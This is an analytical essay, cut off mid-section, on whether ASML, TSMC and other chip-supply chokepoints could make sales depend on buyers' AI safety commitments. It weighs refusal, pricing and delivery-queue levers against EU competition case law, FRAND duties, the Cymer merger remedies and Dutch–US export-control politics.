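# Could access and pricing terms at hardware chokepoints serve as an AI safety governance lever?

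## The idea, the suppliers and the legal terms

Advanced AI models run on specialised chips, and a few companies, called chokepoint suppliers, sell things that nobody can make those chips without. Because these products have no close substitutes, buyers may accept terms that they would refuse from an ordinary seller. The question is whether a chokepoint supplier, or a government backing it, could use this position to promote AI safety by selling to everyone on fair terms, one of which would concern the safe development of AI.

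Suppose the only maker of a certain machine offers every buyer the same contract, with the same prices and one unusual clause. The clause requires any buyer that develops frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a buyer must also let an outside body test each frontier model before release. The maker sells only to buyers that sign.

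In this example, the buyer makes a safety commitment, which is a binding promise about how it develops, tests, secures or reports on advanced AI. A safety condition is the clause that makes the sale depend on that commitment. No chokepoint supplier appears to have sold on such terms for the sake of AI safety, though there are proposals to supply chips only to buyers who accept safety rules.

### Who supplies whom

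The chain begins with the optics for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it gets their lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from a single firm, Carl Zeiss SMT, under an exclusive arrangement. In its *Strategic report* for 2025, ASML told investors that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can build, and that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the parts, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a 2025 OECD survey of the chain. Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in older kinds of lithography, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market.

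ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, and a new one costs roughly $400 million, according to *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Very few companies can use one. ASML's customers include TSMC, Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. One customer accounted for 23.9% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the two largest together accounted for 38.0%. Heise reported that most of the revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from memory makers.

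None of these customers is mainly an AI developer. The nearest to an exception is Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. *ASML產能壓力浮現、Terafab龐大設備需求牽動AI晶片市場布局* (李, 2026) reports that the plant is also meant to supply chips for training the models of Musk's AI company xAI. Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, which is more than two years of output at the 2025 rate. According to 凤凰网, people familiar with the matter say that ASML has left the order almost entirely out of its internal forecasts because it considers the plan too aggressive. If the plant is built, ASML will have a customer whose corporate family includes a frontier developer, and several of the difficulties described below will shrink.

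The next layer is the foundries, companies that make chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan held 75% of the "pure-play" foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. On a broader count that includes companies manufacturing their own non-memory chips, Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected TSMC to reach 44% this year. The difference matters legally because a finding of market power depends on how a court defines the market. The narrower definition is probably the right one for AI, given that TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models, use its technology. Its AI customers include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

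Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but no single firm is a chokepoint for it. SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). A year earlier SK hynix had 64%. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). A memory maker that imposed a safety condition alone would risk losing buyers to the other two, and a condition imposed jointly by all three would be subject to the law on agreements between competitors.

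Nvidia leads among the chip designers. The OECD put its share of graphics processors used for AI above 80% in 2025, with AMD as the closest rival, and attributed part of the lead to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers rely on. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have begun to design their own accelerators, mostly for their own data centres. China's market is diverging from the rest, with Huawei holding an estimated 28% of accelerators there in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%. The designers themselves depend on another chokepoint, the supply of design software and reusable chip blueprints, where Cadence, Synopsys and Arm hold most of the market.

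Cloud companies buy accelerators in bulk and rent them out. In 2022, Amazon had 32% of that business, Microsoft 21% and Google 8%, according to *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield and Hua, 2022), published on Verfassungsblog. AI developers are last in the supply chain, and many of them are tied to cloud companies. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) maps 25 leading companies along the chain and finds widespread partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and trains frontier models itself.

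If ASML put a safety condition in its contract with TSMC, the condition would not by itself constrain any AI developer, because TSMC trains no frontier models. To reach developers, TSMC would have to write the condition into its contracts with Nvidia, Nvidia into its contracts with cloud companies, and the cloud companies into theirs with developers. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause. Each company would have to enforce the clause against its own customers, and each usually faces more competition than its supplier does. Cloud companies deal with developers directly, but they are also the suppliers that developers can most easily leave.

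### Refusing, pricing and queueing

A supplier has three ways to enforce a safety condition. It can refuse to sell to buyers that reject the condition, charge them more, or serve them later.

Refusing to sell is the strongest option and the most exposed to legal challenge. The supplier also loses the sale. Two customers make up 38% of ASML's revenue, so it could hardly refuse to sell to either of them for long.

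Pricing is a gentler lever, and at present it would probably be too weak. Chipmakers do care about price. TSMC was reportedly frustrated by ASML's plans to charge more for its established EUV machines, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*. But a plausible penalty, such as a 5% surcharge on a $400 million machine, would be only $20 million. Hsiao (2026) reported in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* that SK hynix made more than $75 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, at an operating margin of 80%. A surcharge on 20 machines would take less than 1% of that quarter's operating profit. Existing contracts would also limit what memory makers could charge their own customers. About half of DRAM purchase volume is under price ceilings in long-term agreements, according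 to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, so a memory maker could not simply reprice those orders if a customer declined to make a safety commitment.

In the current shortage, suppliers have the most room to set terms through the order of their delivery queue. ASML says it is nearly sold out of EUV machines for 2027, when it can make at least 80, and aims to make 30% more in 2028 (KSL, *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*). Customers are already trying to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). The order of the queue also seems negotiable, since Musk has said that ASML and other equipment makers will speed up their shipments to Terafab (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). Moving a buyer back six months is not an outright refusal,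 but it may hurt the buyer far more than a surcharge. However, this lever lasts only as long as the shortage. And since outsiders rarely see the queue, a supplier would struggle to prove that it had ranked buyers by their safety commitments rather than by private preference.

Competition authorities have acted against conditions on price and supply as well as refusals to sell. The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a submission to the OECD, lists the chip cases. In 2009 the European Commission found that Intel had abused its position by giving computer makers rebates if they bought all or almost all of their processors from Intel, and by paying them to delay or halt products that used a rival's. A court later overturned the finding on the rebates but upheld the one on the payments, and in 2023 the Commission fined Intel again for the payments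 alone. In 2019 the Commission ordered interim measures against Broadcom, which had used price and non-price advantages to get equipment makers to buy exclusively or almost exclusively from it. Both companies used their conditions to keep customers away from competitors. A safety condition doesn't have that purpose, which should count in its favour, but the cases show that competition law still applies when a supplier uses discounts or delivery dates instead of refusing to sell.

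### A duty to serve and a reason not to

FRAND, which stands for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, is a duty on a seller or patent holder to deal with anyone who wants to buy or license, on comparable terms. Most companies have no such duty and may choose their customers. A company can take on this duty by making a promise, as patent holders do when an industry adopts their technology as a standard, or as merging companies do to win a regulator's approval.

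Two related legal concepts are distinct from this idea. A refusal to deal is a supplier's decision not to sell, or to sell only on terms that the buyer rejects. An essential facility is an input that rivals cannot duplicate and that the law may, in rare cases, require its owner to share. The textbook example is the only railway bridge into a city. EUV machines resemble an essential facility, but ASML doesn't compete with the chipmakers who buy them, and the doctrine developed around owners who shut out their own rivals.

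A supplier that committed to both FRAND terms and a safety condition would seem to contradict itself, because FRAND obliges it to serve everyone, while a safety condition gives it grounds to refuse some buyers.

A supplier can avoid discriminating between buyers by setting the same condition for all of them. Even a seller with a duty to serve everyone may turn away a buyer who won't pay, and this isn't considered discrimination because every buyer has to pay. A safety condition could work similarly if the supplier published it in advance, applied it to every buyer in the same position, and let an independent tester decide who had met it. Any company willing to make the commitment could then buy.

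Applying the same safety term to every buyer does more to make it "non-discriminatory" than to make it "fair" and "reasonable". A uniform rule can still burden some buyers more than others, since a large developer can easily afford outside testing and a start-up may not be able to. A supplier with a financial stake in the outcome will also attract suspicion. ASML has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral and holds about 11% of it, so a condition that Mistral met easily and its competitors did not would look like favouritism, whatever the intention. A buyer that rejects the term can still claim a refusal to deal, because the definition includes offering to sell only on terms the buyer won't accept. Uniformity helps the supplier answer that complaint, but the supplier must still show that safety is a good enough reason for the term and that the term is no stricter than safety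 requires.

### Which competition law applies

Each supplier is subject first to the competition law of its home jurisdiction. ASML and Carl Zeiss SMT fall under EU law, where Article 102 of the EU treaty places special duties on dominant firms, meaning those with a high degree of market power. A dominant firm can defend conduct that would otherwise be abusive by showing an objective justification, such as security. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom, Micron and the big American cloud companies fall under US antitrust law, which generally requires firms to deal with others less readily than EU law does. Samsung and SK hynix fall under South Korean law, and TSMC under Taiwan's.

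Competition authorities also act on foreign conduct that affects their own markets. The EU's chip cases were all against American companies. China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), has some authority over foreign suppliers that sell there, and China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025. The EU's authority over ASML may be less simple than the company's European base suggests. *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*, published by DCD in September 2026, reported that ASML had made no sales in Europe so far that year, so a refusal to supply by ASML would first affect buyers in Asia or the United States.

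Belfield and Hua argued in 2022 that writing on competition law had paid too little attention to computing hardware, even though hardware was a main driver of AI progress and a few firms controlled its supply. They also thought hardware was a good target for regulation because chips and data centres are physical, bulky and countable, whereas a regulator can hardly measure a company's data or order its engineers to work for a competitor. A fuller version, *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield and Anonymous, 2023), covers four branches of competition law: mergers, abuse of dominance, agreements between firms and state subsidies. Its merger example is Nvidia's failed attempt to buy the chip-design company Arm. Nvidia offered to keep Arm a neutral supplier to everyone, including Nvidia's competitors. The European Commission judged the promise inadequate, American and British authorities also opposed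 the deal, and Nvidia gave up.

The European Commission has since opened preliminary investigations into AI chips and cloud services, but enforcement among OECD members had been limited up to late 2025, according to the OECD. Competition authorities might not welcome a safety condition. Aguirre pointed out that slowing AI development to deal with its risks could contradict a policy meant to strengthen competition, and that a concentrated supply chain makes it easier for companies both to agree on safety standards and to collude.

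## ASML: what the only maker of EUV machines can ask of its buyers

ASML has promised once before to sell a scarce product on FRAND terms. In October 2012 it announced that it would buy Cymer, a San Diego company that made the light sources inside lithography machines, for about €2 billion. ASML wanted to speed up production of EUV light sources, but Cymer also supplied ASML's competitors, which would now have to buy an essential part from a rival. ASML promised that Cymer would keep supplying every maker of lithography machines, and doing research with them, on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory commercial terms". ASML (2013) repeated the promise when the last regulator approved the deal, and added that chipmakers could still choose another company's light source for an ASML machine.

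### The conditions on the Cymer deal

Both companies dominated their markets. South Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), put ASML's share of lithography systems at 83% and Cymer's share of light sources at 72% in a note for the OECD's *Agency decision-making in merger cases* (2016). Their main competitors, both Japanese, were Nikon, with 16% of lithography, and Gigaphoton, with 28% of light sources, according to *ASML-Cymer merger imminent after Korean approval* (2013). The merged company could have withheld light sources from Nikon. It could also have stopped buying from Gigaphoton, which would have struggled to replace a customer of ASML's size.

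Authorities in the United States, Japan, Taiwan, Germany and Israel had already cleared the deal, as ASML (2013) announced in early May. The KFTC went further and turned ASML's promise into an order, which MLex's *KFTC issues remedies in ASML's acquisition of Cymer* (2013) summarises. The FRAND duty covered both sales and purchases of light sources, so it protected Nikon as a buyer and Gigaphoton as a seller. ASML and Cymer had to run their sales units independently, which made it harder to use one company's products to favour the other's. They also needed an information firewall, presumably because Cymer did research with ASML's competitors and would learn their plans. The KFTC had the same worry a few years later when the equipment maker Lam Research wanted to buy KLA, which makes inspection tools. KLA could see the secrets of other toolmakers and of chipmakers, according to the KFTC's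 note for the OECD's *Vertical mergers in the technology, media and telecom sector* (2019). The ASML order also prohibited abusive conduct in the sale of lithography machines, which protected chipmakers such as Samsung.

The KFTC chose rules of conduct because blocking the merger or ordering a divestiture would have ended the joint work on new lithography machines that was the point of the deal. But when the lens maker Essilor tried to buy a Korean competitor, the KFTC blocked the deal, partly because a company can escape a price cap by launching a new product and partly because conduct rules expire. A safety condition could fail in similar ways. A developer might redesign a model to fall just outside the contract's definition of a frontier model, and the condition would last only as long as the contract.

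ASML's Cymer promise covers light sources and protects other toolmakers, so it doesn't oblige ASML to sell EUV machines to anyone. The KFTC's rule on machine sales comes closer to such a duty, but it bans abuse, which is weaker than requiring ASML to serve every chipmaker on comparable terms. ASML could therefore probably attach a safety condition to the sale of an EUV machine without breaking the Cymer promise, although EU law limits what a dominant firm can demand in the name of safety. The Cymer case put all the obligations on the supplier, so it isn't a precedent for making buyers promise anything.

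Its design is still useful. A supplier that checked safety commitments would see confidential information about its customers' work, and ASML owns shares in Mistral, which competes with some of the developers ASML would be judging. A separate unit behind a firewall could hold that information and decide who had met the condition. An outside tester would be better, but someone at ASML would still have to act on the findings.

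### What Intel, TSMC and Samsung got for their money

ASML's biggest customers helped pay for EUV. In July 2012, ASML announced a programme that let chipmakers buy its shares and fund its research. Intel joined first and committed €829 million to research. TSMC paid €838 million for 5% of the company and promised another €276 million for research over five years, according to TSMC (2012). Samsung joined last and committed roughly €275 million to research, which brought total research commitments to the target of €1.38 billion. Samsung also agreed to buy 3% of ASML for €503 million, Evertiq reported.

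The public terms gave the three investors no preferential access. Mondaq's *ASML establishes customer co-investment program with Intel as first participant customer* quotes ASML's chief executive at the time, Eric Meurice, as saying that the results would be available to every chipmaker "with no restrictions". Intel committed to buying next-generation machines in advance, and an early order may be worth a lot when machines are scarce, but any chipmaker with enough money could have placed one.

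The same three companies are still central to ASML's plans. In September 2026 ASML announced a separate collaboration with each on High NA machines, the newest type of EUV machine, which print finer patterns (Asia Electronics Industry's *ASML Unites With Chip Giants to Advance High-NA EUV*). Meurice's statement was about research results and probably doesn't bind ASML's sales contracts today. But customers who helped fund the technology on the understanding that it would come without restrictions could reasonably object if ASML later added some, so ASML would have to negotiate a safety condition with them.

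### What ASML controls after a sale

Unlike most sellers, ASML keeps a good deal of influence over its buyers after a sale, because an EUV machine needs constant attention from people whom only ASML can supply. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components. It fires a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, and engineers learn some of the maintenance only by doing it, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes how, when a machine breaks down, the company has engineers at the customer's plant while colleagues study the machine's data remotely.

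Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales and 26% more than the year before, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Upgrades add capacity without a new machine. The current standard model, the NXE:3800E, prints 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and ASML upgraded many machines in the field during 2025.

ASML could use this relationship to enforce a safety condition in steps. If a chipmaker broke its commitment, ASML could first withhold upgrades, then software updates and spare parts, and finally its engineers. Each step would harm the chipmaker more than the last, and ASML could reverse any of them once the chipmaker complied. Withholding upgrades would not disrupt existing production, so it is a more believable threat than ending all supply.

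Governments already use servicing in this way. In 2024 the Dutch government clarified that ASML needs a licence to send Chinese customers spare parts and software updates for machines that came under export restrictions after they were sold (AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China*). A customer can therefore lose support for a machine it bought legally.

When Dutch officials asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, ASML assured them that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely, according to unnamed sources in Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Even if the report is accurate, this ability is a poor fit for AI safety, because TSMC's machines print chips for phones and cars as well as for Nvidia. Switching them off because one AI developer had skipped a safety test would punish thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong.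 Withholding parts would also harm those companies, though less severely. ASML's power over a machine is a good way to enforce a chipmaker's promises about its own conduct, such as writing safety terms into its contracts with chip designers or reporting large orders, but a bad way to enforce promises made by developers several contracts away.

### Who decides where the machines go

ASML needs a licence to export an EUV machine, as ASML (2024) noted when the Dutch government extended its rules to more of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Member states make the decisions under the EU's common regulation on exports with both civilian and military uses, according to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026). Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* quoted Reinette Klever, the Dutch trade minister in 2024, as saying of the extension, "I am making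 this decision for our safety." It also reported that American pressure was the reason the Netherlands had never let ASML ship its best EUV machines to China.

That pressure has grown. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the country "will not be dictated to", but the cabinet is preparing for the bill to pass, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill in December (Quell, 2026,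 *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress to object, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten was seeking European support (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

Control of ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, alone gave the Dutch little leverage, according to interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials by Dylan, a former head of policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. The interviews covered the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which the United States asked the Netherlands to stop selling advanced DUV machines to China.

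The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, before it had a deal with the Dutch, but it would not have done so unless it had expected the controls to hold back Chinese chipmaking. An American official publicly called them a "down payment" on an agreement with allies. The American and Dutch governments reached a deal in January 2023. ASML kept shipping machines to China under Dutch licences for another year, on a timetable the two sides had agreed in advance. When the United States noticed how many machines ASML was shipping, it objected, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences in January 2024.

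For most of the talks, the United States held off threatening to use its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology. ASML's machines contain a lot of that technology. Cymer still builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The former American officials gave several reasons for not using the rule sooner, chiefly their wish to preserve alliances. Most tellingly, none of them mentioned fear that the Dutch would retaliate by withholding EUV machines.

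Dylan concludes that a smaller country has leverage only if the larger one can't easily replace the product, would lose more than the smaller country if supply stopped, and couldn't force the smaller country to back down by escalating. The Netherlands meets the first condition and probably fails the other two. The evidence is participants' recollections of a single negotiation, which was over sales to a third country, not a safety rule for American companies. Still, a Dutch safety condition that Washington opposed would face the same problems, and would probably fail faster because it would bind American developers directly.

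Some European researchers are more hopeful. Bruegel argues that American controls on lithography work only with Dutch cooperation, which gives Europe some influence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission’s public consultation for the Chips Act* attributes part of Europe's weakness to national decision-making, which exposes one country at a time to outside pressure, and proposes coordinating export decisions at EU level. That would make the Netherlands harder to pressure, but the United States would keep its leverage because the machines would still contain American parts.

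### What EUV adds to the price of an AI chip

Suppose that the governments agreed and ASML only had to choose between charging more and withholding machines. A rough calculation can show how much a higher price would matter to buyers of AI accelerators, because the result is so lopsided that the inputs needn't be exact.

High NA machines cost up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Standard EUV machines, which made up 44 of the 48 EUV machines ASML sold in 2025, are cheaper, at over €200 million according to Evertiq's *ASML*. The calculation below overstates the cost because it combines the High NA price with the standard machine's speed. The figures marked as assumptions are round numbers chosen for illustration.

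| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one machine | $400 million | Ars Technica, top of the range |
| Rated speed | 230 wafers an hour | ASML |
| Exposures a year | about 1 million | assumes half the rated speed, all year |
| Depreciation | 5 years | assumption |
| Machine cost per exposure | $80 | $400 million ÷ 5 million |
| EUV layers per wafer | 20 | assumption |
| Machine cost per wafer | $1,600 | $80 × 20 |
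| Good chips per wafer | 30 | assumption, for very large chips |
| Machine cost per chip | about $53 | $1,600 ÷ 30 |
| Machine cost per accelerator | about $107 | assumes two large chips in each |

A wafer passes through an EUV machine once for every layer that needs it, so a machine that makes a million exposures a year can handle 50,000 wafers with 20 EUV layers each. In 2025 ASML earned about a third as much from servicing and upgrades as from selling machines. Adding a third to the machine cost to cover both brings the EUV cost of one accelerator to about $140.

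If we also assume the accelerator sells for $30,000, ASML's share is about 0.5% of the price. Doubling everything ASML charges would add another $140, even if every company in the chain passed on the whole increase. To raise the accelerator's price by 10%, ASML would have to charge about 22 times as much as it does now, or nearly $9 billion for a machine.

The assumptions could be wrong by a lot without changing the conclusion. The calculation also leaves out the accelerator's memory, some of which chipmakers print with EUV. But even if these errors and omissions made the true cost four times as high, doubling ASML's prices would add less than 2% to the cost of the accelerator. The companies' accounts are consistent with this. ASML's total sales in 2025, from all its machines and services, were €32.7 billion, well below what SK hynix, one of its customers, took in during a single quarter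 of 2026.

Delaying a machine could hurt a chipmaker much more than a surcharge would. On the same assumptions, in six months one machine can print the chips for 375,000 accelerators, which would sell for about $11 billion. A 5% surcharge on that machine would cost the chipmaker $20 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of a delay, because the chipmaker receives only part of the accelerator's price, and a late machine costs sales only if EUV capacity is what limits production. If memory or packaging is scarcer, the machine might have stood idle anyway. But if the chipmaker lost even a tenth of that $11 billion, the delay would cost it more than 50 times as much as the surcharge.

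ASML's power comes from controlling who can buy its machines. Their price is too small a part of the final product's cost to change what an AI developer does, but raising it could bring in money. A 10% levy on 48 machines a year at €200 million each would raise nearly €1 billion annually. Chipmakers would object, but buyers of AI chips would barely notice the increase, and the money would pay for a great deal of safety testing.

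### Whether ASML would want to

ASML has some commercial reasons to consider a safety condition. It ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, so if a customer left, others would gladly take its place. Its future also depends on AI. ASML sees an opportunity for annual revenue of €44 billion to €60 billion by 2030, and much of that would be at risk if a serious AI accident led governments to halt data centre construction. ASML might reasonably give something up to make such an accident less likely. Because no other company sells EUV machines, chipmakers that accepted the condition wouldn't lose business to a competitor that had bought the same machine without it.

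The reasons against are stronger, at least for a company acting alone. ASML knows lithography but has no particular expertise in judging whether an AI model is safe. Its few large customers can't leave today, but they can fund alternatives. Canon is trying to stamp patterns onto chips instead of printing them with light, though analysts don't expect this to replace EUV soon, according to Dylan. Restrictions would give such efforts more money and urgency. Stanciuc reported that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has made this argument against the MATCH Act, saying that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, but American officials had a similar worry about their own rule, fearing that allies would design American parts out of their products.

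ASML's behaviour in 2023 also gives reason to doubt that it would volunteer for a new restriction, since it sold as much as it could before an earlier one took effect. While the Dutch licences lasted, it shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November, according to reports that Dylan cites, and China's share of its sales of advanced DUV machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45%. The volume surprised even the Dutch government. The episode also suggests that announcing a safety condition long in advance would set off a rush of orders, although ASML could hardly fill them now that its EUV machines are nearly sold out.

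If ASML attached its own conditions to sales, it would invite other governments to demand conditions too. ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to Quell, and China's competition authority has already imposed FRAND duties on Nvidia, another foreign chip company. Beijing could respond to a requirement for outside testing of AI models by asking ASML to guarantee uninterrupted servicing.

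Most of these problems would shrink if the condition came from the Dutch government. Every EUV export already needs a licence, so the government could grant one only if the chipmaker agreed to pass safety terms on to its customers. ASML could then tell Samsung and TSMC that it had no choice, as it already does with its Chinese customers. The Dutch would have to show that the risks of advanced AI count as security grounds for export control, which until now have mostly concerned military use. They would also need American support, because the United States could respond to a condition it disliked by restricting the parts that ASML buys from California.

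## Hilti and Android Auto: when a dominant firm in Europe pleads safety

If the Dutch government ordered ASML to impose a safety condition, the order would give ASML legal cover. Without an order, a buyer could complain that ASML had abused its dominant position, and ASML would have to argue that safety justified the condition. Hilti, a nail gun manufacturer, made that argument and lost in the best-known European judgment on it.

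### Hilti's nails

Hilti, based in Liechtenstein, was Europe's largest maker of nail guns powered by small explosive cartridges. The cartridges came in plastic strips that Hilti had patented, but other companies could make the nails. Two of them, Eurofix and Bauco, sold nails for Hilti's guns in Britain and complained to the European Commission that Hilti was using the strips to shut them out. Hilti sold strips to some customers only if they also bought its nails, and gave smaller discounts to those who bought strips alone. It asked its distributors in other countries not to sell strips that would end up with Eurofix, and it refused to honour the guarantee on guns used with other companies' nails. When British law entitled its rivals to a licence for the strips, Hilti demanded about six times the fee that the head of the patent office eventually set.

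In 1987 the Commission fined Hilti 6 million ecus (the euro's predecessor). Hilti challenged the decision before the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) in *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). The court found that Hilti had 70% to 80% of the market for nails that fitted its guns, and was therefore dominant.

Hilti argued that its rivals' nails were dangerous and that it owed users a duty of care. It submitted laboratory reports on corrosion and brittle steel, and legal opinions on a manufacturer's liability in England, Germany and France. But Hilti had never reported the nails to the British authorities or raised the problem with their manufacturers. According to the Commission, it had also failed to warn users and had told its salespeople not to put criticisms of the nails in writing. Hilti admitted that it could have protected users in less restrictive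 ways.

The court didn't need to decide whether the nails were dangerous or whether Hilti was sincere, because Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them. If Hilti had asked for a ban, its rivals would have lost nothing they were entitled to if the authorities agreed, and Hilti would have found it hard to keep calling the nails dangerous if they refused. The court therefore said it was "clearly not the task" of a dominant company to drive out products that it considered dangerous, "rightly or wrongly". The judges also worried that competition law would lose its force if a company's own reading of liability law could override it. Hilti appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and lost in 1994.

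ASML is in a better position than Hilti was, because Hilti sold nails and stood to gain whenever a builder stopped buying from Eurofix. ASML makes no chips and trains no AI models, so a court would have less reason to think safety was a pretext. Its stake in Mistral weakens this argument but doesn't remove it, at least if Mistral has to meet the same condition as everyone else.

However, the court's argument about who should judge danger doesn't depend on the two companies being competitors. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) cite *Hilti* for the general principle that it is not a dominant company's role to make other companies obey the law. So *Hilti* probably applies to a supplier like ASML, although with less force.

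ASML's best reply is that Hilti had an authority to turn to. Where no law requires developers to test their models, a supplier has nobody to complain to, and waiting for the authorities means accepting the risk. But legislators may have considered such a requirement and decided against it. The reply is weaker still in Europe, where the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a Commission office enforces that requirement.

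The same dispute also produced a safety clause that survived. The licences that Eurofix and Bauco obtained for the cartridge strips required them to take "all reasonable precautions" to make the strips safe and suitable for Hilti's guns. According to the European Commission (1987), Hilti and Eurofix agreed on the wording after the head of the patent office found that the public interest justified it. Hilti also promised to honour its guarantee when customers used other companies' nails of "matching quality". A dominant company could evidently insist on safety if a public authority had approved the requirement, or on a quality standard that any manufacturer could meet. But both standards concerned products that went straight into Hilti's guns, and a test of an AI model has a far weaker connection to the machine that printed the chips.

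### When the owner must share

A chipmaker that rejected ASML's condition would want a court to make ASML sell without it. EU law makes compulsory access hardest to obtain when a company has built something for itself. The leading case is *Bronner*, from 1998. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through its home-delivery network. The Court of Justice set strict conditions, which Bronner was unlikely to meet because he could also sell his paper by post and in shops. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes the test in a way that comes down to four steps:

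1. The dominant company developed the input solely for its own use, and refuses to give it to another company, typically a competitor.
2. The input is indispensable. The other company can't realistically duplicate it or get an equivalent elsewhere, and can't enter or survive in the market without it. If there is a substitute, even a less convenient one, the claim normally fails.
3. The refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the company that asked. If that company would keep only a small niche, this doesn't count as effective competition.
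4. The refusal has no objective justification.

If the input is a patent or other intellectual property, the refusal must normally also hold back technical development, for example by preventing a new product that customers might want. The test is strict because forced sharing interferes with property and freedom of contract, and may discourage companies from building anything they would have to share.

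EUV machines would easily pass the second step, but the case stops at the first because ASML builds them to sell. This helps the chipmaker, because the strict test then doesn't protect ASML and a court would judge its conduct under the ordinary rules on abuse. The chipmaker would still have to show that ASML departed from normal competition in a way that could exclude competitors, which is difficult when the supplier doesn't compete with its customers.

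In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court of Justice drew a related distinction between refusing access and granting it on unfair terms. Slovakia's former telephone monopoly had a legal duty to let competitors use its lines, but offered them unfair conditions. The court held that competitors didn't have to prove the lines were indispensable, because ordering a company to improve its terms interferes less with its freedom than forcing it to deal with someone it has turned away. A safety condition would usually count as a term of access rather than a refusal, since ASML would be offering machines to anyone who accepted the condition.

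The Commission's guidelines also treat delay as a way of restricting access, and they list unclear terms and slow replies to requests as possible abuses. So if ASML moved a buyer back in its delivery queue because the buyer refused a safety commitment, it would need to publish its queue rules and apply them promptly.

A company can't rely on the strict *Bronner* test if a law or contract already limits its freedom to refuse access. ASML's FRAND promise on light sources after the Cymer merger probably has this effect. A supplier that voluntarily offered FRAND terms with a safety condition could be in the same position, and would have to defend the condition as a fair term of sale instead of claiming a right not to deal. The Court of Justice laid down a separate procedure for FRAND patent disputes in *Huawei v ZTE*. American courts are more reluctant to make any company deal with another, as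 in Intel's dispute with Intergraph.

### What Google could refuse

The Court of Justice had a chance to apply these ideas to a digital platform in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel X launched JuicePass, an app that helps drivers find and reserve charging stations. That September, it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Google first replied that it supported only media and messaging apps. When Enel X asked again in December, Google cited security and the cost of developing a template, the software that lets a category of apps run on the car's screen. Google published a template in October 2020, more than a year after Enel X complained to the Italian competition authority.

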